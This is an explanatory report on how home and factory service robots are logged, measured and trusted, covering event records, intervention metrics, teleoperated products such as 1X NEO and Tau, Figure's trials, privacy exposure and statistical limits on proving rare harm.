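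### The data needed to reconstruct an event

A video may show the gripper opening, but not which controller opened it or why. An investigator needs several records that share one timeline.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Camera images, and sound if the household allows it | What happened around the robot, and did anyone call out? |
| Commands with their sender, and the resulting joint positions and forces | Did the arm carry out its commands, and what did it touch? |
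| The current plan step and the facts behind it | What was the robot trying to do? |
| Monitor scores, thresholds and alarms | When did the monitor detect the problem? |
| Each transfer of control, with its number | Who or what was in control? |
| Network delay and the age of the operator's image | What could the operator have known? |
| Versions of the model, software and settings | Which other robots would behave the same way? |

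The camera's clock and the arm's clock have to agree closely. A dropped glass falls 11 centimetres in the first 0.15 seconds. If the clocks differ by 0.15 seconds, the glass may appear to fall before the gripper opens or well after it.

Even a complete record doesn't show why a learned policy produced a particular movement. Developers can test a possible explanation by editing the recorded images, for example to remove the glare on a glass, and running the same version of the policy on them to see whether the action changes. If the policy starts from random noise, the replay must also use the original noise sample, because a different sample could change the action on its own.

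1X writes in *NEO Factory* (2026) that it can trace every NEO home robot down to individual components and the torque on its screws. If an event record contains the robot's serial number, investigators can also use these hardware records to check whether robots that drop glasses share a batch of gripper parts.

### Saving the minutes before an alarm

NEO has two 8.85-megapixel cameras, which 1X rates at 90 frames a second. At one byte per pixel, they would produce about 1.6 gigabytes a second, or 57 terabytes in a ten-hour day. If compression reduced this to 2.5 megabytes a second, each robot would still produce 90 gigabytes a day, almost all of it uneventful footage of someone's home.

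A rolling buffer lets the robot save video of an incident without keeping everything it records. The buffer holds the last two minutes of video, about 300 megabytes, and new images overwrite the oldest ones. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot copies the buffer to permanent storage and records for another minute. The saved video therefore includes the time before the alarm, when the cause is most likely to appear. The copy has to survive a power failure, because people will want to investigate events such as a fall that damages the battery.

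In the hypothetical fleet, the robots would save 13.5 hours of video out of 1,000 robot-hours in response to 270 alarms a day. But the monitor would also miss 20 failures a day, and the robots would save no video of these. If a resident found a broken glass an hour later, the robot would already have overwritten the images.

Two additions reduce this gap. First, a collision, a handover, a lost connection or a resident pressing a button can also trigger a copy. Second, the robot can keep its non-visual data for the whole day, since 100 four-byte measurements taken 50 times a second amount to only 720 megabytes in ten hours. These data would still show when the gripper opened and whose command opened it.

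### Live telemetry and the event record

Telemetry is the stream of data that a robot sends while it works, such as its position, battery level and camera images. It has to arrive quickly, so the software may skip late messages or reduce the picture quality when the network is slow. Losing half a second of old video hardly affects an operator, but an investigator may need that footage. The robot should therefore write its own complete, ordered event record, even when the connection is down.

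The record also needs protection against later changes, because the company that stores it may be liable for the damage. A common method is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any data into a short number, and it is practically impossible to find different data that give the same number. For each new entry r_i, the robot computes

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, r_i).

If someone alters entry 50, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A company that holds the whole log could recompute them all, so the robot has to regularly send its latest hash outside the company, such as to the owner's phone or an independent time-stamping service. Anyone can then detect changes to earlier entries by comparing the log's hashes with the ones sent. If the chain contains only the hash of a video, the household can have the video deleted without breaking the chain.

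A hash chain does not correct wrong entries, so if a faulty sensor records an occupied rack slot as free, the error stays in the log. It also does not help detect that the robot has stopped recording, unless the robot writes entries at fixed intervals so that a gap is noticeable.

### A broken glass in the log

Suppose one of the 100 robots fails to place a glass in the dishwasher and calls an operator, and the glass breaks. Times in the invented log below are measured back from the moment the glass hits the floor.

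| Seconds before impact | Entry |
|---|---|
| 95 | The checker approves "place glass", with a free slot recorded in the upper rack. |
| 41.3 | The glass touches the edge of the rack. The failure score passes its threshold, and the robot saves its video buffer. |
| 41.1 | The fallback holds the arm still. |
| 40.5 | The robot sends a help request. |
| 12.4 | Transfer 42 gives the operator control. The image on the operator's screen is 0.1 seconds old. |
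| 5 | The age of the image rises to 1.1 seconds. |
| 1.4 | The robot's elbow pushes against the rack, which rolls back six centimetres. |
| 0.7 | The operator sends "open gripper". |
| 0.4 | The gripper opens, and the glass falls from a height of 75 centimetres. |

The transfer entry and the command suggest that the operator dropped the glass, though the video alone might suggest that the policy did. The operator's decision was sensible given what the screen showed when the command was sent, which was an outdated image from 1.8 seconds before impact, when the rack was still under the glass.

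More training for the operator would therefore do little to prevent a repeat. A better remedy is a rule that keeps the gripper closed when the operator's image is more than, say, 0.3 seconds old. The software version shows which other robots lack this rule. The contact at the elbow also matters, because it moved the rack without triggering a stop.

The fleet's statistics record this episode as one correct alarm, one intervention and one failed task. They would also record one intervention if the glass had been saved, so the intervention count alone is not enough to tell whether human help worked.

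### Five figures for the same day

An intervention rate measures how often people step in, but it means little without its unit. Suppose a robot works for ten hours and performs 20 tasks. People step in once during each of three tasks, for 15 minutes in total.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy by time | 1 − 15/600 | 97.5% |
| Autonomy by task | 1 − 3/20 | 85% |
| Autonomy by step, with ten steps per task and one affected step per intervention | 1 − 3/200 | 98.5% |
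| Interventions per hour | 3/10 | 0.3 |
| Average time without help per intervention | 585/3 | 195 minutes |

All five figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. A resident who wants to go out while the robot works needs the figure by task, because about one task in seven will need a person's help. A company planning its staffing needs the figure for operator time, because one hundred such robots would take up 25 hours of operators' work a day, enough to keep two and a half people busy.

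Small changes in the definition can raise the reported autonomy without any change to the robot. If the company counts the 14 hours on the charger as autonomous, autonomy by time rises to 99%. If a technician watches for all ten working hours but touches the controls for only 15 minutes, the figure stays at 97.5% because time spent watching is not counted.

A robot can also finish a task without help and still do it wrong. If the robot put the plates in the wrong cupboard in one of the 17 tasks it did without help, it completed only 16 of 20, or 80%, correctly on its own. In assessing autonomous robots, the research institute Epoch AI considers success rates, types of failure, speed compared with a person, cost, and how well a skill carries over to new places and objects.

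### 1X NEO: sold with human help

1X opened pre-orders for NEO on 28 October 2025. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter around that time. SMARTmania adds that the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and almost fell while closing a dishwasher. A person with a virtual-reality headset steered it throughout.

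1X openly sells this help as a feature called Expert Mode. At the start of a booked session, the owner gives the expert access by voice or phone. The expert works in the United States and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head. Light rings at the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected. Owners can also steer NEO themselves through an app and a headset. SMARTmania reports that 1X promises to blur people in the picture and to let owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter.

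Scheduling protects the household from unexpected visits but makes the expert a poor safety layer, because an expert booked for the evening cannot help if NEO gets stuck in the afternoon. 1X has initially blocked cooking, which removes the danger of NEO getting stuck with a hot pan.

Crowe (2025), the editor of a robotics trade publication, argues in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* that the company should go further and offer NEO as a body for remote cleaners and carers to control. He had never seen a humanoid complete a household chore such as laundry from start to finish. Remote work would bring in revenue long before the robot could manage alone. It would also mean that connection quality and operator workload affected every task, not only the difficult ones.

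How NEO performs for ordinary customers remains unclear. 1X reported bookings for 10,000 robots within five days, but a booking required only a refundable deposit of 200 dollars. On 30 April 2026, 1X announced that its factory in Hayward, California, had started full production. The first robots were going to its own employees to test at home, while some customers would receive theirs in 2026 and others later. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* likewise describes deliveries to private customers by the end of the year as a plan.

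Late in 2026, in *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner*, an article about a property purchase by 1X's founder, Dagens PS found no confirmation that customer deliveries of NEO had begun, though some customers may already have one. Tests in employees' homes are a weak substitute for customers' experience, since employees know the robot's limits and can report a fault to a colleague.

### Tau Robotics: a technician for every cleaning

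Tau Robotics has robots working in customers' homes. In 2026 it opened an invitation-only pilot in San Francisco for up to 1,000 households, at $30 an hour. Technicians supervise the robots, viewing their camera feeds through virtual-reality headsets. Koch, the company's head, told CBS News that the robot cannot climb stairs and that mostly humans direct where it vacuums.

An autonomy figure is hard to derive from this. If a technician chooses each patch of floor and the software moves the arm, the figure would be high if it counted arm movements but close to zero if it counted decisions. TecnoAndroid's account of the same service describes people steering the robots live. A second-by-second log of who held control would show how much the software does.

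The question matters for Tau's plan to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. Its first cleanings took about 1.6 hours each. At that rate, 1,000 cleanings would take about 1,600 robot-hours a week and require about 40 full-time technicians if each supervised one robot. If each could supervise four, Tau would need about ten, but each technician would see less of what happens around any one robot.

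Residents also need a way to stop such a robot themselves. A spoken "stop" reaches a remote technician only if the microphone picks it up over the noise of the vacuum cleaner, the connection carries it and the technician is listening. A button on the robot avoids all three conditions, while onboard software that recognises the word still needs the microphone to pick it up. The event record should include the sound and the state of the audio link, so that an investigator can tell whether the technician ignored a call or never heard it.

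### Figure's trials in 30 homes

On 17 September 2026, the Californian company Figure published results for Helix 2.5, a learned model that controls its humanoid's whole body. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where Figure had never collected data. The Kommersant column by Леви, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports a total of 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%.

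According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure set the test rules beforehand and gave no credit for partial success. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the four corners lay within an inch of each other. An attempt failed if a human intervened for safety. For each task, Figure used the same fixed version of the model in every home, and the data used to teach the tasks included none of the toys, towels or bedding.

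Most of the success came from earlier training on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behaviour. A model with the same design and task data but without that training succeeded in 9% of attempts (Леви gives 8.3%). Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure had already taught the robot all three tasks elsewhere, so the trials tested whether known skills work in new homes with new objects.

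The same robot would have looked much better if Figure had reported the share of toys collected rather than the share of whole tasks completed. If the robot collects each of 14 toys with a probability of 96%, independently of the others, it collects all 14 in about 56% of attempts. The whole-task rate matters more to a household, although a resident might not mind picking up the last toy.

If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 61%. It is probably wider, because the robot made an average of 14 attempts per home and a difficult home may have caused several failures. Figure also produced the results itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have had no independent peer review.

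The overall rate is a very poor measure of safety because it counts a towel corner two inches out of place the same as a robot that someone has to stop before it hits a person. The 183 failed attempts could include no safety interventions or dozens. Figure ran the trials in homes it had rented, so even a low number of interventions would not show how the robot behaves around a family with a toddler and a dog.

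### Figure 02 at BMW

Figure's previous robot, Figure 02, spent much of 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, where a conventional robot welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, more than 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 parts. BMW Group gives practically the same numbers, but the two companies ran the project together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent measurements would be.

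Assembly Magazine lists goals for the robot's cycle time, accuracy and interventions. The robot had 37 seconds to load the parts and 84 seconds for the whole cycle, with a target success rate of 99% per shift. At the pilot's average of 72 parts an hour, a 99% success rate per part would allow about seven misplaced parts in a ten-hour shift.

Figure's list of highlights gives the number of hours, parts, cars and steps walked, but not the number of interventions. The reported totals are consistent with many interventions. They average three parts per car. If each 84-second cycle supplied one car, the 30,000 cycles would have taken 700 of the 1,250 hours. The robot may have spent the other 550 waiting for the line, working more slowly than planned or standing still while someone reset it. Readers would need a log of interventions to distinguish these possibilities.

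BMW also adapted the factory. Besides adding the barriers and partitions mentioned earlier, it improved the plant's 5G coverage, according to Market Business News. BMW Group stresses that it had to involve its IT, workplace safety, production and logistics specialists early on. A household has no such staff, and its wireless network may not cover every room.

BMW concludes that humanoids can safely do precise, repetitive work. Even if nobody was hurt in 1,250 hours, the rule of thumb introduced earlier would show only that injuries occur less than about once in 400 hours, and only behind those barriers. At a rate just under that limit, the hypothetical home fleet, which works 1,000 hours a day, would have more than two injuries daily. BMW is continuing at Spartanburg with the next model, Figure 03. BMW Group says its new features include soft components designed to make it safer.

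Some factory robots begin under human control and gain autonomy later. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) announced that an operator steers its wheeled humanoid, AIR, at the start of every job. The system learns from recordings of each run, and the company expects AIR to do the task itself within about a month, with the operator available for unfamiliar situations. The company also claims 98% reliability for an earlier two-armed system that handled cables. Readers cannot compare that figure with the others without knowing the number of attempts and how human help was counted.

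### Longer operation on pavements and in care homes

Robots that only drive have worked among the public for longer, but reports on them have similar gaps. Serve Robotics, a listed American company whose robots deliver food along pavements, used two main operating measures in its financial filings for 2024: the average number of robots active each day and the hours they were available for deliveries. Investors can tell from these how much the fleet worked, but not how often a remote operator had to guide a robot across a road or free it from a kerb.

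The European research project STRANDS used more informative measures in the 2010s. Its mobile robots worked at security and care sites, including a care home in Vienna, for a combined 104 days. The researchers measured how long a robot remained available before it failed beyond recovery or an expert had to step in without being asked. Either event reset the count to zero. They also recorded the share of the permitted time that the robot spent on its tasks, because an idle robot can easily avoid interventions. The robots drove around, talked to people and observed rooms but did not handle objects, so the results provide little evidence about how often robots break things such as glasses.

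Research on care robots has mostly measured outcomes other than the safety of physical help. Market Business News cites a 2025 review of 41 studies on robots for older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life along with concerns about safety and ease of use. The studies covered several types of robot, some meant for company rather than physical help, so improved mood in people who talk to a robot is not evidence that a humanoid can safely help them out of a chair.

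The published figures for NEO, Tau, Figure's home trials and the BMW pilot leave out much of what a buyer or investigator would need:

- interventions per task and per hour, with help the robot requested counted separately from unprompted interventions
- the share of working time during which a person was steering or watching, and the number of robots per operator
- failures that the robot did not detect
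- falls, unwanted contacts with people and emergency stops, per hour of operation

Companies have understandable reasons to withhold such data. A competitor could present an honest count of falls as proof of a bad robot, while a company that detects fewer of its falls would look better. A common definition of a fall would reduce this problem, but companies would still benefit from poor detection unless someone outside the company could check the logs.

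### What the cameras expose

The image an operator uses to free a stuck plate also shows the letters next to it. Goldberg, the Berkeley researcher, warned in CBS News that Tau's cameras could record receipts and bills. Tau keeps its robots' video to train its models. Koch replied that the company has full control over the data because it built the cameras, network and computers itself. This may keep outsiders from getting the data, but it does not limit what Tau's own staff can see.

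In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes, and contract workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures. According to SMARTmania, some workers shared images, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed groups on social networks. The testers had agreed to the data collection, but the contracts forbade sharing the images.

Each of the usual protections covers only part of the problem.

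| Protection | What it protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring people | Faces and bodies that the software detects | Letters, medicines, family photographs and the layout of the home |
| No-go zones | Rooms the robot may not enter | Anything visible through an open door |
| Approval of each session | The household from unannounced remote visits | Guests and children who never agreed |
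| Refusing use for training | The data from reuse in later models | Live images sent to an operator or server |
| Storage on the robot | The archive from a leak at the company | Live sessions, and the archive if someone steals the robot |

Blurring also has to work in almost every image, because one clear image is enough to recognise someone. If the software misses a person in 1% of images, at 30 images a second, the operator gets a clear view about once every three seconds. Strong blurring also creates a safety problem, because it can hide a child's fingers next to the gripper. One solution is to replace people with sharp outlines, which hide the face but show where the hands are. The outlines have to be accurate, and the operator cannot check them against the original image.

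No-go zones involve a similar trade-off. A robot barred from the bathroom cannot film there, but it cannot clean there either, as SMARTmania points out. It also cannot help someone who has fallen there.

Owners of 1X's NEO robot can refuse to let the company use their data for training, although 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, regards sharing as part of a social contract with early buyers. Even if they refuse, the robot sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task. 1X promises not to store these data. Owners cannot verify this from home, but an outside auditor with access to the servers could.

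According to Crowe, Kyle Vogt, who is himself developing a home robot, believes consumers accept such trade-offs more readily than people expect, as they did with Airbnb and Uber. He may be right about sales, but a home robot may film a family for years, along with visitors who had no say in buying it, whereas a person ordering a taxi shares information about one journey.

Rolling buffers can reduce the exposure. In the hypothetical fleet, saving three minutes of video per alarm would keep about eight minutes per household a day instead of ten hours. A third of those alarms are false, so reducing false alarms would also improve privacy. The robot can delete each clip after a fixed period unless someone reports damage or an injury.

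The robot can encrypt each saved clip so that opening it requires any two of three keys, held by the household, the company and an independent body. A company with sole access may withhold evidence of its own mistake, and a household with sole access may do the same when a visitor is hurt because someone had disabled a safety function. With three keys, the company cannot browse the archive alone, and neither the company nor the household can block an investigation if the other and the independent body agree to it.

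## How trust in service robots is assessed

Residents decide whether to leave a robot alone to clear the table based on trust, which is their willingness to rely on it, and few will read its event log first. Whether the decision is wise depends on the system's trustworthiness, which is how reliably and safely the robot, its safety layers and its operators work together. Koeszegi and Vincze (2022), in *Trust in Robots*, want robots to be both safe and perceived as safe. Perceived and actual safety can change independently. A friendlier voice may raise trust without making the robot any safer, and people may not notice the added safety of a better brake.

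### Trust that matches the robot's abilities

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's abilities. Overtrust exceeds those abilities, and distrust falls short of them.

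Relying on automation too much or too little causes problems. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. They also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost the benefits of using them. In a home, a parent who relies too much on a robot may leave a toddler alone with it because it has never bumped into anyone. A resident who relies on it too little watches every task, and so saves little time by having the robot clear the table.

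Trust that matches a robot's average performance can still be wrong for the tasks that matter. Suppose 16 of a robot's 20 daily tasks involve only plates, and it completes 95% of them. The other four involve thin glasses, and it completes 70% of those. Its overall success rate is 90%. A resident who expects 90% on every task is slightly too cautious about the plates and far too confident about the glasses. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which a person distinguishes between a machine's functions when trusting it.

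### Questionnaires, bets and choices

Many researchers measure trust with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, such as that the system is dependable or that they are wary of it. The newer Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, by Ullman and Malle, separates trust in a robot's performance from trust in moral qualities such as sincerity. For example, a household may consider a robot capable and still suspect that it sends pictures of their letters to the manufacturer.

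People's predictions of a robot's success can show whether their trust is calibrated, whereas a questionnaire score such as 5.5 out of 7 cannot, because it does not correspond to any success rate. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people online to predict whether a robot would succeed at picking up and placing an object. Each participant first watched one of 11 videos, which showed a success, one of five kinds of failure, or one of those failures followed by a success. They then watched two more videos, both of successes. After each of the three videos, participants bet money on either the robot or a coin toss.

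Money gives people a reason to answer carefully, but a coin flip is a low standard to compare a robot against. If a bet on the robot pays the same as a bet on the coin, choosing the robot shows only that someone expects it to succeed more than half the time. Researchers could replace the coin with a lottery that wins 90% of the time to test whether people overestimate a robot with a 90% success rate.

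Other studies observe whether people follow a robot, check its work or override it. In Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues' *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), participants worked on a second task while deciding whether to let a robot make a delivery by itself or steer it by hand. A statistical model inferred from these choices how each person's trust changed, and its estimates corresponded to the participants' own ratings. Lee and See list workload, awareness of the situation and confidence in one's own skill as other influences on such choices, so someone may let the robot deliver alone only because the other task is urgent.

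| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How people judge the robot, and on which qualities | Whether they would rely on it, or whether they are right |
| Prediction or bet | Whether expectations match the success rate | How people act when they are busy or frightened |
| Following, checking or overriding | What people do | Why they do it |
| Any of these, repeated over weeks | How trust changes with experience | How people respond to harm too rare to occur in the study |

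Repeated measurement becomes more important as robots improve. At 99.9% success per step, about one ten-step task in 100 fails. A laboratory session with two such tasks has only a 2% chance of including a failure, while eight weeks at 20 tasks a day would include about 11. Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2015), in *Integrating Constrained Experiments in Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction*, ran an eight-week study with twelve participants in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a test home. Long studies are expensive, so they tend to be small, which makes it hard to tell a general pattern from the habits of a few people.

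### Following a robot that has just made mistakes

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from a staged fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot led people one at a time to a conference room. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", and a hidden researcher controlled it. For some participants, it first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Once the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the participant had used to enter.

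All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it guide badly a few minutes before. The institute's total of 42 volunteers includes smaller additional trials. In some of these, an experimenter told participants that the robot had broken down. In others, the robot directed participants to a dark room blocked by furniture, and some still obeyed.

All 13 participants followed the faulty robot, a clear result despite the small sample. If people in the same situation followed a faulty robot less than 79% of the time, all 13 would do so in fewer than one experiment in 20. It is less clear whether they followed it because they trusted it. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Participants may also have trusted the university not to endanger them. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people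 did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, notes that this work left many factors unexplored and proposes virtual reality because convincing emergencies are hard to stage in person.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested whether people would obey a robot when there was no emergency. Participants met a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or erratically and then made strange requests. According to Cision's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, the 40 participants had to decide whether to pour orange juice into a plant pot, throw away unopened letters and log into a password-protected laptop. Almost 90% followed the instructions.

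The faults lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but hardly changed what they did. A company that relied on questionnaires alone would have expected far more caution than participants showed. Compliance did vary with what the robot asked for, including whether the effects could be undone, so a single overall figure would obscure these differences. People may also have obeyed out of politeness or curiosity, or because they assumed that the researchers had approved the request.

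Robohub reports on a field test at Harvard in which Serena Booth's robot asked people to let it into a student residence. Individuals admitted it in 19% of trials, and groups in 71%. Only one of the 108 participants stopped to question whether the robot had access. None of them had seen the robot work, so their decisions could hardly reflect its reliability. In a home, a visitor may therefore obey a robot's request that the owner would refuse, such as to open the front door for it.

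### Apologies, explanations and repeated failures

After a failure, a robot can apologise, explain what happened, promise to do better or deny responsibility. In the delivery study by Mangalindan and colleagues, long explanations restored trust best after a failure, while denial was best at preventing its loss. In earlier experiments that *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises, however, an apology in which the robot took the blame could restore trust better than denial, and denial sometimes did worse than no response. These responses also lose their effect as failures accumulate, and a broken promise reduces trust more than simpler responses do.

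Good performance alone may be enough to restore trust. Violette and colleagues found that successful runs restored people's confidence after a failure, although the robot had neither apologised for it nor explained it. However, renewed confidence after two or three successes is weak evidence that the developer has fixed the fault, because a robot that fails one task in ten still completes the next two 81% of the time.

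More seriously, most of these experiments count higher trust as the better result. If a robot's denial keeps trust high after it has broken a glass, the resident will keep handing it glasses. A useful explanation might be that the robot cannot see clear glass in the evening light. In the earlier example, this explanation should lower the resident's expectations for glasses towards 70% and leave those for plates at about 95%. Researchers could test whether explanations have this effect by using separate predictions for each kind of task.

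### Telling people what an unseen robot is doing

A home robot often works in another room, where nobody can watch it. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026) had 30 adults ask for water, snacks or fruit, which a mobile robot called Stretch fetched from a separate room. In one condition, participants heard nothing about Stretch's progress unless the task failed in the end. In the other, the humanoid robot Pepper stood next to them, announced each stage and showed it on a screen. If Stretch failed, Pepper told them and asked whether Stretch should try again. Everyone experienced both conditions, in varying order.

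| Measure | Silent | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Successful deliveries | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Total time | 196 s | 187 s |
| Share of the robot's working time spent attending to the task | 15.8% | 84.6% |
| Understanding of what the robot was doing, out of 5 | 3.12 | 4.31 |
| Dependability, out of 5 | 3.36 | 4.18 |

Most participants (83%) preferred the updates, and they rated Stretch as much more dependable with them, although its success rate was practically the same. Trust cannot have been equally well calibrated in both conditions, but it is unclear which was closer to the truth because nobody asked participants how often they expected Stretch to succeed. The dependability score also included a sense of control, and only the condition with updates let people decide about a second attempt, so their approval may partly reflect having that choice.

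Updates also take up more of people's attention. Multiplying the average shares by the average working times gives about 26 seconds of attention per delivery in the silent condition and 116 with updates. At 20 deliveries a day, that would be nine minutes compared with 39. A version that reports only failures might save most of this time, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one. They also point out that a short laboratory session cannot show how people's reliance develops at home.

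### Crediting the robot with the operator's skill

Human backup gives households a good reason to trust the service as a whole. It gives them a much weaker reason to trust the robot. Let s be the share of tasks that the robot completes alone and r the share of its failures that an operator corrects. The household sees a success rate of

s + (1 − s)·r.

With s = 90% and r = 80%, this is 98%. The resident sees one failed task every two and a half days and may conclude that the robot rarely makes mistakes. If the internet connection then fails, or the company cuts its night shift, failures rise to two a day. The resident's trust was justified while somebody was on call, but nothing in the robot's behaviour showed when that changed.

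Human fallback can also lead people to expect protection it cannot provide. A parent who has watched an operator free ten stuck plates may feel safe leaving a child in the room with the robot, although no operator can react fast enough to keep the robot from hitting the child.

Residents need to know who is controlling the robot, how many recent tasks needed help, and what the robot can do when no operator is available. 1X's NEO has a light that changes colour during a remote session, but this shows only who is in control. Technicians supervise every cleaning in Tau's service, so a customer who watches a spotless job learns little about what the software could do alone.

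Research on remote operation has focused more on operators than on households. In Capy, Kwok and colleagues' *From Canada to Japan* (2025), 24 people in Canada each operated a robot arm in the same room and a robot in Japan, moving a bottle with each. They rated the local robot's competence at 4.87 out of 7 and the remote one's at 4.46, a small but statistically significant difference. Distance may not explain the difference, because the two robots were different models and participants completed the task 96% of the time with the local one and 75% with the remote one. The study did not measure how people feel when a stranger operates a robot in their kitchen.

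*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) suggests that information alone may not be enough to earn trust. A version of the coaching robot with little transparency but user control received an average trust rating of 4.46, compared with 4.10 for a version with high transparency but no user control. If the same applies to remote operators, households will value being able to refuse a session more than being told that one has begun.

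A simple, direct test of disclosure would show two groups the same robot succeeding 98% of the time, but tell only one of them how often an operator had helped. Both groups would then predict how often the robot would succeed with and without a connection to the operator. Good disclosure should keep the informed group's prediction near 98% with the connection and lower it to about 90% without it.

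### What a run of harmless tasks proves

A resident can learn from experience how often a robot drops plates, but injuries are too rare to judge this way. In ten years at 20 tasks a day, a robot performs 73,000 tasks. Even if one task in 100,000 caused an injury, nearly half of all households would see none. Those households could not tell this robot from one ten times safer, so evidence about rare harm has to come from whole fleets.

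The 3/n rule of thumb used earlier shows how long a fleet's harmless record has to be. If each task causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tasks in a row are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing that fewer than one task in a million causes harm therefore takes 3 million harmless tasks. The hypothetical fleet would need 1,500 days, or more than four years, to complete them. If one task caused harm, the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7 and the time to almost 2,400 days. Even at a rate of one in a million, a million such robots would harm someone 20 times a day, so the target is not excessive.

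Tasks in the same home are not independent, which weakens the result further. If the danger comes from an unprotected staircase, each home counts as one trial, however many tasks the robot does there. After 100 homes without an injury, up to 3% of homes could still have such a hazard, and running the same 100 robots for longer does not lower this figure.

Developers also have to count the trials in which a robot completes its task but behaves unsafely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Its main measure is the share of trials that end in safe success. Developers need to report the other three outcomes as well, because this measure doesn't show how many of the remaining trials were unsafe. A fleet with 1,795 safe successes and 205 safe failures has a rate of 89.75%, and so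 does one with 1,795 safe successes, 198 safe failures and seven trials in which a robot endangered somebody.

### Updates, rescues and missing reports

Four years is a long time for a robot to keep the same software. If the developer releases an update every 30 days, the fleet completes only 60,000 tasks with each version, enough to show a harm rate below one in 20,000. Showing a harm rate below one in a million for each version within a month would take 5,000 robots.

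Tasks completed before an update still count as evidence if the developer can show that the update does not affect the behaviour being assessed. A new voice menu probably does not change the risk of collision, but a policy that clears tables faster may increase it. Yang and colleagues would accept minor changes after targeted tests but may require a new evaluation of the whole system when core behaviour changes. They would not release an update only because it improves the average score.

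Human rescues make a robot look safer than it would be alone. If operators prevent 90% of the injuries it would otherwise cause, 3 million harmless tasks show only that the robot alone would injure someone less than once in 100,000 tasks. If operators prevent a share r of injuries, the upper bound on the injury rate of the robot alone after n harmless tasks is 3/(n·(1 − r)). Nobody knows r exactly, because some rescues were unnecessary. To estimate it, the developer can replay each rescue in simulation to see what the robot would have done without help, and count unclear cases as harmful. The bound for the robot with its operators remains valid only while the company keeps as many operators, with the same training.

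Missing reports also increase the number of tasks needed. If a harmful event has a 50% chance of being recorded, the fleet needs 6 million tasks without a reported event instead of 3 million. Yang and colleagues warn that a record without harm may reflect little use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck.

### Grades from T0 to T5

Since no single number covers all this, Yang and colleagues propose six levels of trustworthiness. A level applies to one robot configuration, with its tasks, surroundings, supervision and evidence, not to a product in general. They assess five dimensions: capability, safety, technical safeguards, evidence, and control during use. The weakest safety-critical dimension limits the level, so excellent table-clearing cannot make up for a missing emergency stop. The right-hand column below adds a test an assessor could run for each level.

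| Level | What the developer can justify | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing yet, for example because a demonstration may have included unreported teleoperation | None |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within physical limits, under constant supervision | Command too much force and see whether an independent limit holds |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and timely human help | Cause known faults and see whether the robot stops |
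| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, with timely requests for help | Add an untested kind of glass and see whether the robot asks before grasping it |
| T4 | Several tasks, and foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help | Cut the connection during a task and see whether local protection still works |
| T5 | A claim that stays valid as software and surroundings change | Check whether past updates led to new tests and, where necessary, restrictions |

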